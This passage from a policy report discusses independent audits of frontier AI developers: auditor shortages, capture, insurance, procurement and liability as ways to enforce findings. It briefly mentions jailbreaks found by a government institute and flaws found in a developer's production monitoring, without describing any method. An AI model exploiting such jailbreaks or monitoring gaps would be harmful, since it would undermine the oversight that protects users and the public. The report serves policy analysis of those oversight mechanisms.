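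In response to this objection, the think tank interface argues that a mandate would create the missing industry, because steady demand would give firms a reason to train auditors and competition would lower prices. New York City's experience partly supports this. Its law took effect a little over a year and a half after it was enacted, including two delays, and auditors did appear. But many of their audits were poor, even though they mostly consisted of calculating a few ratios. Illinois will therefore need some way to tell good audits from poor ones by 2028.

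A shortage of qualified auditors is therefore a weak objection to a yearly compliance audit of a few companies. It is a much stronger objection to the FRONTIER Act's twice-yearly assessments of whether catastrophic risk is acceptable, which need rarer skills and more judgement. Governments could help by paying to train auditors before they are needed. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out a plan to build a market for this kind of work.

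### Capture and the cost to smaller companies

CDT has also warned about capture and "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast. Capture happens when inspected companies gain so much influence over the inspectors or their rules that the inspections serve the companies. A regulatory moat is a rule that big companies can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't.

Laws that set a revenue threshold mostly avoid shielding large developers from smaller competitors. A $1 million audit would cost the smallest developer covered by Illinois's SB 315 about 0.2% of its annual revenue. It would cost a company with $20 million in revenue 5%, but the bill wouldn't require that company to have an audit.

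Audits could still put small developers at a disadvantage even if no law required them. If hospitals and insurers began to demand audits, as AVERI hopes, a small developer might have to pay for one before it could sell to them. The think tank interface argues that a larger market for assessors would help small developers most, because big companies can hire experts directly while small ones have to buy advice from outside. This is plausible if prices fall a long way, but it wouldn't help small developers that need an audit before then.

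Capture is the more serious danger for frontier audits. Auditors who train at two or three leading developers may treat those developers' habits as the definition of good practice. They would then fail a new company for using a different and perhaps better safeguard, and pass an established company despite a familiar weakness. Regulators could reduce this risk by setting standards for results, such as how much effort it takes to break a safeguard, instead of requiring the specific safeguard that OpenAI or Anthropic uses.

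### What would make a developer act on a finding

Even a flawless audit report has no effect if the company ignores it. The Council on Foreign Relations finds that AI lacks a wider system for turning assessments into changes in how companies deploy their models. Bogen made a similar point in September, citing the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation, according to Broadband Breakfast.

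Developers sometimes act on outside findings without being forced to. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute reported before the release of GPT-5.6, and told METR and Redwood that it had patched the flaws they found in its production monitoring. These are the clearest cases of outside assessment changing what a frontier developer did, but they were easy cases, because OpenAI had agreed to the tests and blocking a jailbreak usually costs much less than cancelling a launch. They give little idea of what a company would do if assessors found that its most profitable model was unsafe to sell.

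| How a finding could gain force | What would happen | Effect on frontier developers so far |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory correction | An official orders the company to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | Government action has withdrawn or delayed models, but without a public audit |
| Publication | Customers, reporters and investors react to the report | No clear case of a costly change |
| Insurance | The insurer charges more or refuses cover until the company fixes the flaw | No known case |
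| Procurement | A government or large customer refuses to buy the model | No known case based on an audit |
| Liability | Victims or state officials use the finding in court | States have sued OpenAI, but no judgment has tested the use of an audit |

Government orders clearly can change a developer's conduct. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reports a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export-control order and a two-week restricted rollout of GPT-5.6. It is much less clear whether the public became safer. Third Way, which argues for compulsory vetting in *Check Before Launch*, complains that the administration never explained why it lifted the restrictions on Anthropic or what had changed to make the model safe. It also asks whether the administration would have treated another company the same way, given Anthropic's quarrel with the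 Department of War.

An audit could give such orders a stronger basis. The auditor would describe the flaw, an official would set a deadline for fixing it, and the auditor would return to check the fix. De Mooy suggests publishing the thresholds and timelines for review while keeping the government's own tests secret, as export rules have long done for encryption. The developer would need a right of appeal, because auditors make mistakes. In the example with a test that catches 80% of flawed models, 70% of alarms would still be false. It would make sense to follow an alarm quickly with a second investigation, and to issue an order only if that investigation confirms the flaw.

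Publishing an audit report requires little enforcement and lets people with no legal power over the developer act on the findings. But customers can respond only if they understand the report and have an alternative. Most job applicants in New York City would never have found the hiring audits, and those who did got tables of ratios with little explanation. A hospital's technology department could make much better use of an audit of a frontier model, but it might still keep the model if every rival had similar weaknesses.

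The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory insurance as an alternative to certification by bodies that developers choose and pay. An insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk, and it can lower a developer's premium each year for a good result in a strict audit, without waiting for a regulator.

Insurance encourages safety best when the insurer would pay the loss in full. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 billion, and a new safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The insurer's expected payout falls by $5 million, so it might lower the premium by that much, while the total expected loss to everybody falls by $5 billion. If the safeguard costs $50 million, the developer won't buy it for the discount alone, even though it is worth 100 times its price. Insurance could therefore encourage developers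 to prevent data breaches and ordinary cyberattacks, but would do far less to prevent the disasters that most audit bills address.

Insurers may also decline to cover AI at all. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, so that developers know whether they are covered. They also want governments to buy only from frontier developers with explicit insurance for these risks.

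**Procurement.** The same proposal would write audit requirements into government contracts, strictest for uses such as health and defence. A government can do this faster than it can pass a general law, and a developer that wants the contract has to agree. But a small contract gives the government little leverage, and a defence department that urgently wants the most capable model may waive the audit, particularly if every qualified supplier falls short in the same way. Unless the audit covered the whole company, a developer could also satisfy the contract with a specially protected version while selling a weaker one to everyone else.

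**Liability.** A company that ignored its auditor's warning would look careless in court, which gives it a reason to act. Some states are instead trying to reward good audits. The Institute for Law & AI describes a pilot in Connecticut, where the consumer-protection department may approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates would help a company defend itself but wouldn't shield it completely.

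New York City shows how liability can discourage disclosure. Employers there had reason to fear that a published audit would be used as evidence against them, and some apparently preferred to risk the city's small fine. A frontier developer in a similar position might narrow the audit or ask for softer wording. Lawmakers can counter this by making the penalties for concealing a finding exceed the liability from disclosing it. They could also partly reduce liability for a company that publishes a bad finding and promptly fixes the problem, but not for one that publishes the finding and does nothing.
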